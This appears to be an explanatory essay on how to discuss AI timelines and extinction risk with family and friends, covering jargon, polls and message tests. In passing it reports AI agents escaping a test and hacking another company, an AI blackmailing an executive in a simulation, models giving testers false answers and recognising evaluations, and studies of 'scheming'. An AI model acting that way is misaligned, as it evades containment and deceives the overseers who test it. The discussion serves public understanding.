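# Explaining AI timelines and existential risk to people outside the field, and making decisions that cannot wait

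## The ideas, the vocabulary and what most people have now heard

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Existential risk, often shortened to x-risk, is the danger of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. For about two decades, a fairly small circle of researchers and enthusiasts has discussed the two subjects together, mostly with one another, and has developed its own vocabulary. Many in that circle now expect AI to transform the world within years, and some think it could kill everyone. Their partners, parents and friends often don't know the vocabulary or the reasoning. This becomes a practical problem when a couple has to decide whether to have a child, or when a family has to decide whether to pay for a long degree.

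Suppose a woman tells her husband over dinner, "My timelines are short and my p(doom) is 20%." He thinks she is talking about work and asks which project is running late. She says she means AI timelines. He asks what the 20% is a percentage of, and when she answers "doom", he laughs because it sounds like a joke. She takes the laugh as his opinion of her view, though she hasn't yet explained her view to him.

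### The terms and where they came from

She most likely uses "timelines" to mean the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. AGI has no agreed exact definition, so two people can name the same year and expect quite different things to happen. A proper timeline should also include probabilities for a range of dates, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and an even chance by 2034, which her sentence leaves out. "Short" means sooner than other people in her circle expect, so her husband can't tell whether it means two years or fifteen.

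P(doom), where p stands for probability, is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Despite the mathematical notation, the estimate usually isn't calculated, and the term doesn't specify a deadline or what counts as doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several well-known estimates, which measure different things and so aren't directly comparable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given 10% to 20% for extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

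Her 20% also depends on two ideas she never mentioned, superintelligence and alignment. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and most arguments about extinction concern such systems rather than today's chatbots. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People with a high p(doom) typically believe that superintelligence is coming and that nobody yet knows how to align it, while those with a low one typically doubt at least one of these claims.

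The vocabulary has several sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later ran an Oxford institute on humanity's long-term prospects, set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper. His definition covered extinction and any disaster that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, so the term includes futures where people survive but have no say in what happens. AI researchers began using AGI in the 2000s as a name for something broader than programs that play chess or sort mail. Much of the rest, including the habit of attaching a percentage to almost any belief, spread through LessWrong, a website that the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and through the network around it, known as the rationalist community. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, brought the same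 ideas into charities and careers.

This history gives sceptics one of their better arguments. For *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article of September 2026, Broad and Metz spoke to Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who was at Oxford when the subculture formed. He said too many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, objected that the frame of the discussion predates deep learning, the method behind current systems, and has not changed since. The age of a belief does not settle whether it is true, since a correct early warning would have the same history. Still, a husband who asks "would you have believed this anyway?" is asking a fair question, and his wife should have an answer that draws on what AI systems have done since.

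### Why the speaker does not notice the gap

In a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky named a common problem in explaining unfamiliar ideas. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to explain. Yudkowsky suggested that people expect this distance to be short because humans evolved in small bands where everyone knew much the same things. Someone who had found a spring behind the next hill had only one step to explain. When the distance is ten steps, the speaker explains only the last one or two, the listener hears a wild claim with little support, and each decides that the other is being unreasonable. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but this account of how conversations fail does not depend on it.

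In the couple's case, at least four steps are missing: that AI may soon do most mental work, that this work includes building better AI, that the builders cannot reliably determine what their systems will aim at, and that a system much more capable than its overseers might be impossible to correct. Each step is open to dispute, but the husband heard only a number and has had no chance to dispute any of them.

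A different finding explains why she skipped the steps without noticing. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber coined the phrase "curse of knowledge" for the trouble informed people have predicting the judgments of uninformed ones. The best-known illustration is an experiment Elizabeth Newton ran for her doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1990. Newton gave some participants, the tappers, a list of 25 well-known songs and had them tap the rhythm of one on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted beforehand that listeners would name half the songs correctly. The listeners named three of 120, or 2.5%.

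The tappers were off by a factor of twenty because each of them heard the melody in her head while she tapped, and the listener heard only knocking. The 2.5% figure doesn't transfer to conversations about AI, since tapping removes the tune altogether and Newton's listeners, unlike a husband, could not interrupt to ask what they were missing. But people explaining AI probably also overestimate how well they are understood, so a speaker's sense that she has been clear is poor evidence that she has been. If she asks her husband to say back what he understood, his answer is better evidence.

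### What listeners had heard by late 2026

Until recently, it was safest to assume that a listener had heard nothing about existential risk from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has tracked this since December 2022 by asking people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, ordered from most to least probable. People count as aware if they write "AI" or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". The group recruits 300 American adults, all fluent in English, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

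Its four surveys found 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest. With 300 people, chance can move a figure near 15% by about four percentage points in either direction, so the step from 12% to 15% may be noise. The rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be explained by chance. The survey's author calls the method rough, reports that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself. The trend is more reliable than that single figure. Readers of the survey also pointed out that someone may know the AI argument well and still rank three other dangers above it, in which case the method would undercount awareness.

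The subject reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was advertising its products. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure of the race would lead companies to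 do.

Hubinger then backed him in public, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and giving his own figure of over 10%. Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post on 9 September, and by 13 September paddo's (2026) blog post *I Agree With Jacob* put the count at 169 million. View counts overstate readership, since X includes people who scroll past without reading, but other evidence also suggests that the news spread widely. *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, described questions at a Bible study in Miami and at a children's hockey game in New Jersey, and a more than tenfold jump in visits to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which closed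 on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That summer's news that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, had already made people more receptive to such warnings.

The same coverage gave people reasons to discount the warning. The Journal's reporters called the view that AI will lead to human extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts, while Axios presented Hubinger's position as one that some of the field's most influential figures have held for years. The two descriptions can both be right, because very few experts expect extinction but a number of prominent ones think it has a chance of 10% or more. Listeners who read only the Journal article will have a quite different idea of where experts stand from those who read only the Axios one.

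### Why one poll finds a quarter and another nearly two-thirds

By early September, polling had found that 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article, reported the figure, and the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg carried the article in translation without naming the pollster. The figure is nearly three times the Observatory's 24%, but the two measure different things, so they could both be right.

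The Observatory's question requires people to think of AI unaided. The other kind of question supplies the idea and asks for a reaction, and plenty of people who would never have raised the subject will agree that it sounds plausible. In 2023, the pollster YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Hardly anyone worries about an alien invasion, so a sizeable share of the answers to any such question must reflect a willingness to agree with whatever is on the list.

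The open question also allows only three answers, so a person who fears nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more than AI won't name AI, however seriously she takes it. A yes-or-no question about AI lets her report that concern wherever she ranks it.

The bar is also lower for the 64%, because AI could become powerful enough to pose a serious threat without causing extinction, and "somewhat likely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. The percentage reported from a survey can also vary greatly depending on which answers are counted. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An editor can truthfully report 17%, 37% or 63% from those answers.

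Prompted polls give conflicting results. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll covered by Android Central, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 60% thought it likely that AI would help with problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% must have expected both. They may have expected AI to do one and then the other, but it seems more likely that people agreed with each statement as it came. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 6% of those voters named AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, since people can care about something they feel unable to affect. But people who state a belief to a pollster and leave it out of every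 other judgment probably haven't thought it through.

These figures all come from the United States, and nobody can infer from them what a particular husband or mother believes. They are most useful as a warning against assuming either that a relative has never heard of the danger or that they already agree about it.

### Listeners who know the conclusion already

Older advice on explaining AI risk treated raising the subject as the hard part, because the speaker had to bring up human extinction without seeming obsessive and show that serious people worried about it. By the autumn of 2026, news coverage had made this much easier, but it had done much less to explain how AI could lead to extinction. The teenage children of Rakesh Shah, a software executive in Texas, drew on a film instead. When he talked about AI with them over dinner, they wondered whether the "Matrix world" was imminent,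 according to the Journal's report.

Listeners may also have a different danger in mind from the speaker's. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A husband and wife can agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what follows from that, because she means loss of control and he means terrorists using chatbots.

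Concern about AI has also started to divide along political lines in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A speaker may find that a parent already associates the subject with one party.

Asking what the other person has heard, and what they made of it, now does more good than starting with an introduction, because the answer shows which steps of the argument they are missing and which they got wrong from a headline. Sometimes correcting them will mean making them less alarmed. Axios observed that people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of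 safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe. Someone who took from Coxon's post that the experts expect everyone to be dead by 2030 has read "could" as "will". A worried speaker who wants to be understood has to correct that, even if the stronger version would have won the argument.

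## Replacing specialist terms with plain words

A speaker who wants to correct a misreading first has to make her own sentences clear. When sentences about AI are unclear, a few specialist words are usually the cause. Suppose the woman from the dinner table tries again a week later and says, "I updated towards short timelines after seeing what agents can do." She can make that sentence clear in four steps.

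She starts by marking every word that her husband would not use in the same sense. "Timelines" is easy to spot. "Updated", "short" and "agents" are harder, because they look like ordinary English. Then she works out what each term means in her sentence. "Updated" means she changed her mind, "agents" are what changed it, and "short timelines" refers to her new belief without spelling it out. Next she replaces the terms with a concrete claim: "At work I watched an AI program do in an afternoon what takes my team a week. I used to think AI was twenty years from doing most office jobs, and now I think it may be under ten." Last, she checks whether the new version leaves out anything true. If her forecast was about all mental work, "office jobs" is too narrow, and she should widen the claim.

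Asking what a specialist term means sometimes shows that the speaker has nothing specific in mind. If a forecaster can't name the ability she is forecasting, a plainer word won't help, because she doesn't yet have a forecast to explain.

### Twelve replacements and what they lose

| Term | Plain replacement | What the replacement loses |
|---|---|---|
| timelines | "when I think AI will be able to do most office work" | Every other ability. Two people can agree about office work and disagree about scientific research. |
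| x-risk | "the danger that AI kills everyone" | Futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Adding "or takes over for good" restores them. |
| AGI | "AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can" | The dispute over where exactly the line lies. |
| superintelligence | "AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task" | Only brevity. |
| alignment | "getting AI to do what its makers or users intend" | The question of whose intentions count when makers, users and everyone else disagree. |
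| p(doom) | "I think there's a one in five chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" | Nothing, but the speaker now has to choose an outcome and a date. |
| takeoff | "the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it" | The speed, which is what people who use the word mostly argue about. She should add "in weeks" or "over ten years". |
| recursive self-improvement | "AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next one" | The further, disputed claim that each round comes faster than the last. |
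| agent | "an AI program that carries out a job of many steps on its own" | The older technical sense, which covers any system that picks actions in response to its surroundings. |
| update | "that changed my mind a bit" | The rule behind the word, which is to shift a belief in proportion to the strength of the evidence. |
| prior | "what I thought before I heard this" | The idea that the starting belief is a probability, which evidence then raises or lowers. |
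| transformative AI | "AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did" | The point that such AI need not match people at everything. |

Some losses of precision matter even among specialists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can do "most" cognitive work as well as humans. A forecaster who uses that definition should expect AGI sooner than one whose definition says "any" cognitive work. "Alignment" is even less precise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists it among widely used terms that lack a consistent definition, since it can refer to one user's wishes or to the values of a whole society.

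*How to discuss AI Risks*, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, recommends replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", and "alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". "Human extinction" is clear, but it leaves out permanent loss of control, as shown in the table. "Worst-case outcomes" seems to me no better than the original term, since a listener can take it to mean mass unemployment or a stock market crash.

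"Keeping AIs under human control" is concrete, but it doesn't mean the same thing as "alignment". A company could control a badly aligned system by cutting it off from the internet, and a well-aligned system might be impossible to switch off. The swap is probably harmless in a first conversation, because the AI that worries people is neither aligned nor controllable. But it doesn't work for a speaker who fears a government with perfectly obedient AI, because that AI would be under human control.

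The Center also offers a two-sentence summary: many experts believe that people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control them. It contains no specialist terms, but "soon" and "a good chance" are as vague as "short timelines". The Center for AI Safety's shorter *How to Talk About AI Safety* warns against jargon but ends with "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and "existential threat". People stop noticing words they have used for years, so marking the terms has to be a deliberate step.

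### What jargon does to a listener

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and three colleagues published the most relevant experiment in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). They had 650 American adults read three short paragraphs online about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions full of jargon, and the rest read versions in everyday words. According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the first group read that a surgical robot succeeded because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the second read that it succeeded because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky".

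Readers of the jargon versions reported less interest in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Some could hold the mouse over a difficult term to see a definition, worded exactly as in the plain version, but they felt just as excluded. Shulman's explanation is that specialist words make readers feel they don't belong, and a definition comes too late to change that.

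*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on the same participants, gives the detailed figures. Readers rated the plain versions 5.27 out of 7 for ease of reading and the jargon versions 4.57. Offering definitions made no detectable difference to that rating, but it was associated with slightly higher support for the technologies (about 0.2 points).

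Two features of the experiment's design limit what a speaker can learn from it. The researchers measured only how hard the reading felt, not how much anyone understood. The explanations also appeared in a text box that readers might not open, which is a weak form of help. A wife who explains "AGI" as she uses the term gives her husband the meaning whether or not he asks for it, and nobody in this experiment received that kind of explanation.

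Jargon may do less damage when people badly want the information. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested 393 Americans in the first weeks of the pandemic lockdowns. Jargon made texts harder to read by about half a point out of 7 for flood risk and three-quarters of a point for emergency policy, but had no detectable effect on a text about COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock attribute this to urgency, but familiarity could also explain it, since people were hearing pandemic vocabulary every day. Among people who found the text equally easy to read, those whose version contained jargon rated it about a third of a point more credible.

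The credibility that jargon lends an explanation can be undeserved. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed amounted to "because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". People found such explanations more satisfying once the researchers added jargon about colliding "charged leptons", and invented words had the same effect. Readers had noticed the gap in the plain version and assumed that the technical words filled it. Adding jargon to a complete explanation did not help, and replacing its plain words with jargon made it less satisfying.

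The sentence "A misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic because takeoff would leave us unable to correct it" is partly empty in the same way, and a polite husband may nod without understanding it. In one of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, asking people to write their own explanation reduced the inflated ratings. This is another reason for the speaker to ask him to say back what he understood, and to try explaining the step herself without the specialist terms.

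In *How to Communicate Science to the Public?*, König, Altenmueller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 171 publications. They recommended avoiding jargon and explaining any necessary technical terms, though they found mixed evidence on whether simple language improves factual knowledge. They also noted that it can make an author seem less expert, and some researchers worry that easy texts make readers overconfident. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) looked for both problems among 1,192 people and found neither. Readers of the plainer texts also rated the author's integrity and goodwill higher.

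In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, Rethink Priorities showed about 2,100 American adults one of the field's terms, such as "existential risk reduction", a description of it, or both. People generally liked the terms alone less than the descriptions, mainly because more of them gave neutral answers, probably because they didn't know what the terms meant. Liking a phrase is also a poor measure of understanding it, so these results don't justify choosing the most popular wording over the most accurate.

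### Words that suggest a mind

Everyday English creates a different difficulty, because its plainest verbs for what AI does are verbs for what people do. An AI "wants" something, "lies" to a tester or "escapes" from a test. Critics object that such words imply that the AI has a mind. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how a speaker can benefit from a word's everyday meaning and retreat to a narrow technical one when challenged, sometimes without intending to mislead anyone. One of its examples is "agent", which brings to mind someone who deliberates and can bear blame, while the system itself is a loop that generates text, runs other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

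Their description of the loop is accurate, but it does not settle what the loop can do. A program that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it deliberated. There is also a respectable case for describing programs with human verbs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. People who play against a chess program do this constantly, since "it wants my queen" predicts the next move far better than anything they could work out from the code. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, AI agents built on language models can literally have beliefs and desires. Some of those agents store their observations and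 goals as English sentences. Other accounts require an inner organisation more like a human's, so the question remains open.

The verbs "wants", "lies" and "escapes" need different handling. "Wants" is a fair summary when a system keeps working towards a result after people put obstacles in its way, and the speaker can describe exactly that. "Lies" is a stronger claim, because lying requires believing something other than what one says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that a model may treat a described situation as role-play. "It gave the tester a false answer, though its own notes had the right one" is safer and more informative. "Escapes", as in the summer's news about OpenAI's agents, is accurate about where the programs went but also suggests a captive longing for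 freedom, when a program might leave a test environment only because finishing its task required it.

Researchers make these slips too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of studies of AI "scheming", accepts that talk of beliefs and goals may be a reasonable shorthand but finds that the evidence often doesn't support it. One paper it discusses claims in its title that language models often "know" when someone is evaluating them. The researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. A correct answer shows that a model can tell tests from ordinary use when asked, but most people would take "know" to mean more than that.

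### Whether such words change what people think

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested the critics' assumption that human-like wording changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States, aiming to recruit participants with no background in computer science. They kept 815 responses after excluding people who did poorly on a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

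Four of the five reading packets were neutral explainers. Two covered large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix. For each subject, the researchers edited one packet to describe the systems in human terms and the other to avoid doing so, keeping the content the same. For example, one language-model packet said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited warnings: a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report in which an AI blackmailed an executive in a simulation.

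The researchers compared 13 measures, covering responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured human-like wording making no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. With the language-model packets alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers.

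The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet judged AI's effect on society more negatively than before (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). Their views on the replacement of workers and on the responsibility of users and developers barely changed. The result for loss of control, the danger most relevant to the packet, was inconclusive.

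These Doomsday figures come from surveying the same people before and after reading, with no comparison group. The safety-testing questions also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of that drop. The result on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times. Doomsday readers also used more human-like language afterwards when describing a chatbot conversation, but they were describing a different conversation the second time.

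So a speaker need not worry that saying "thinks" or "decides" once will mislead her husband about AI, and removing the word probably won't help much. Her claims will probably matter more than her choice of verb. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure could have effects that one session does not. The packets they edited were also neutral explainers, whereas in an argument about AI takeover, a verb can take the place of a missing step. For example, "It will want to survive" assumes a motive that the speaker ought to argue for.

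Their editing method is mostly useful. They replaced human verbs with less human ones, so a model that "thought about" a problem now "processes" it. But they also rewrote sentences to make AI a tool that people use, which can introduce a falsehood. If a program broke into a company's computers and nobody had asked it to, "people used AI to break in" is less true than "the AI broke in".

### Terms worth keeping

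Some terms are worth teaching because the listener will soon meet them with no one there to explain. "Superintelligence" was in Jacob Coxon's resignation post, "agents" appear in ordinary headlines, and "AGI" is in company announcements. "Existential risk" is also worth teaching now that so many people are looking it up, as is "alignment" for someone who wants to read further. In conversation, plain English can replace "update", "prior" and "takeoff", and "p(doom)" needs explaining only if the listener has seen it.

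The speaker should give the idea first and its name second: "Some companies are trying to build AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. You'll see it called AGI in the papers, though writers don't all mean the same thing by it." The listener then has a description to go with the name and can check the next article he reads against it.

She should also ask why she wants to keep a term. Shulman told Chris Woolston, a freelance writer, that early-career researchers tend to rely on technical language to show that they belong. Using "P(doom)" can serve the same purpose among people who follow AI, but her husband isn't one of them and has no use for that signal.

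### One paragraph, line by line

Here is a paragraph of the kind she might send to a friend who follows AI:

> My prior was that transformative AI was decades off, but I've updated a lot. Once agents can do AI research we get recursive self-improvement, and takeoff could be fast. Nobody has solved alignment, so a superintelligence could want things we don't. That makes AI the biggest x-risk, and my p(doom) is 20%.

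For her husband, she can change the opening line to "Five years ago I thought I'd be old before AI changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Now I think it could happen before our daughter finishes school." He can picture both dates. This version leaves out how confident she is, which she should add if he asks.

The line about research needs a longer plain version: "If AI programs learn to do nearly all the work of building better AI, each version could help build the next. AI might then go from about as capable as us to far more capable in a year or two." The original said "we get", as if the process were certain to follow. To write the claim out, she had to choose between "will" and "might" and say how long a "fast" change would take.

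"Nobody has solved alignment" can become "Nobody knows a reliable way to make such a capable AI do what its makers intend. It might work towards something else, and we might not be able to stop it." This version uses "work towards" instead of "want" because it describes behaviour that people could observe. It also states that we might not be able to stop the AI, which the original only implied. The listener can then ask why we couldn't just switch it off, and the speaker should answer.

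The final line gave a number without an outcome or date. With both added, it becomes "I think there's about a one in five chance that by 2050 AI has killed everyone or taken control for good. I can't think of anything else as likely to do that." If she puts extinction alone at 10%, she should tell him so and explain what the other 10% covers.

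## Deciding what the conversation is for and what to say first

The rewritten paragraph is clear enough for her husband to argue with, but it may be the wrong way to open. It ends on a one in five chance of catastrophe, and she may want to talk about why she is sleeping badly, or whether they should take on a bigger mortgage. Her first sentence should depend on what she wants him to know or do by the end of the conversation.

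### Four purposes

People who raise AI with someone outside the field usually want to inform the listener, explain their own worry or work, win support for a policy, or reach a decision together.

Suppose her father has read about Jacob Coxon's resignation and asks what the fuss is about. He wants information, so she has succeeded if he can explain afterwards why some researchers fear a catastrophe and why others don't. She isn't trying to raise his estimate of the danger. If he sides with the researchers who aren't worried, or lowers his estimate because he found a weak step in the argument, she has still informed him.

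When a woman tells her husband why she lies awake, or why she wants to leave a bank for a job testing AI models, she is talking about herself, and he can fully understand that without sharing her forecast. If she opens with evidence for the forecast, she makes it sound as though he has to agree before he can sympathise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* similarly wrote that the best statements of concern don't pressure the other person to agree, which leaves them free to think about what they heard.

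Campaigning for a policy is different, because a neighbour who signs a petition has done what the campaigner asked, whatever his reasons. She needs to offer him a rule he can support and a reason that matters to him, even if a different reason matters most to her.

A joint decision needs options and a deadline. The couple may never agree on when AI will match people at most work, and they may not have to. If she opens with the argument that AI could cause human extinction, they can spend the whole evening on a question that doesn't affect their decision about the mortgage.

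Conversations also go wrong when the two people have different purposes in mind. If she is explaining her worry and he thinks she is trying to talk him out of a second child, he will dispute every step of her argument, because agreeing with any of them will seem to weaken his case for having the child. She can prevent this by telling him her purpose at the start.

Most of the evidence on how to open a conversation comes from message tests, which show people different texts or arguments and measure how their views or intentions change. Campaigners ran several of these tests, so the results are most useful to someone seeking support for a policy.

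### What moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to get Americans to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online, weighting the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

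Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did very well and performed about equally. Existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues summarise it as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another. Someone who finds all four alarming still has to pick one as the least compelling, so a message that comes last may still have worried people. Nor does a high rank, even first place, show that a message would get anyone to attend a meeting. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. With only three messages per theme, a single sentence can also greatly lower a theme's score. The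 mental health theme would have averaged zero, but one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled the average down.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation and want public pressure for AI regulation that would also cover catastrophic risks. They say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so their result is awkward for their own side. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation, although the result also supports the strategy their paper argues for.

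A British trial supports them on extinction but contradicts them on jobs. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, a group that researches social movements, proposed to find out which messages get people to act. In March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, environmental harm scored highest on the index at 100, followed by jobs at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. These are index scores, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

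Jobs may have come first in the American survey partly because its six themes did not include the environment. The two studies also used different methods in different countries. Extinction came last in both, which is the best evidence against leading with it in a petition.

The essay also makes a much weaker comparison, between a London march in February 2026, which it treats as the high point of campaigning on extinction, and a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the march and over 1,800 signed the petition, but signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. The march was also not purely about extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by one of the organisers, describes it as a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, with the two groups represented in equal numbers.

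### A real incident against a famous name

In 2026 the American firm Engagious ran focus groups in which participants registered their reactions on a dial as they heard a script. It held the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises both rounds.

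In the first script, the reason given to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that had looked like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

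The incident probably helped, but the test can't show how much because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them. The summary gives no scores or number of participants and names no client. According to its *Swing Voter Project* page, Engagious tests and refines messages for businesses and advocacy groups. The summary recommends a script for persuading people to support AI safety rules, so it is best read as a campaign consultant's advice.

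One of its findings is that participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included compulsory incident reporting and a way for companies to switch off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". A speaker who wants a neighbour's support for incident reporting may not need to persuade him that AI could cause human extinction.

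### What changes belief and concern

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 article in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat and dismissed talk of extinction as hype. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

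Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The second experiment came closest to supporting the critics. Readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where people in all conditions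 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

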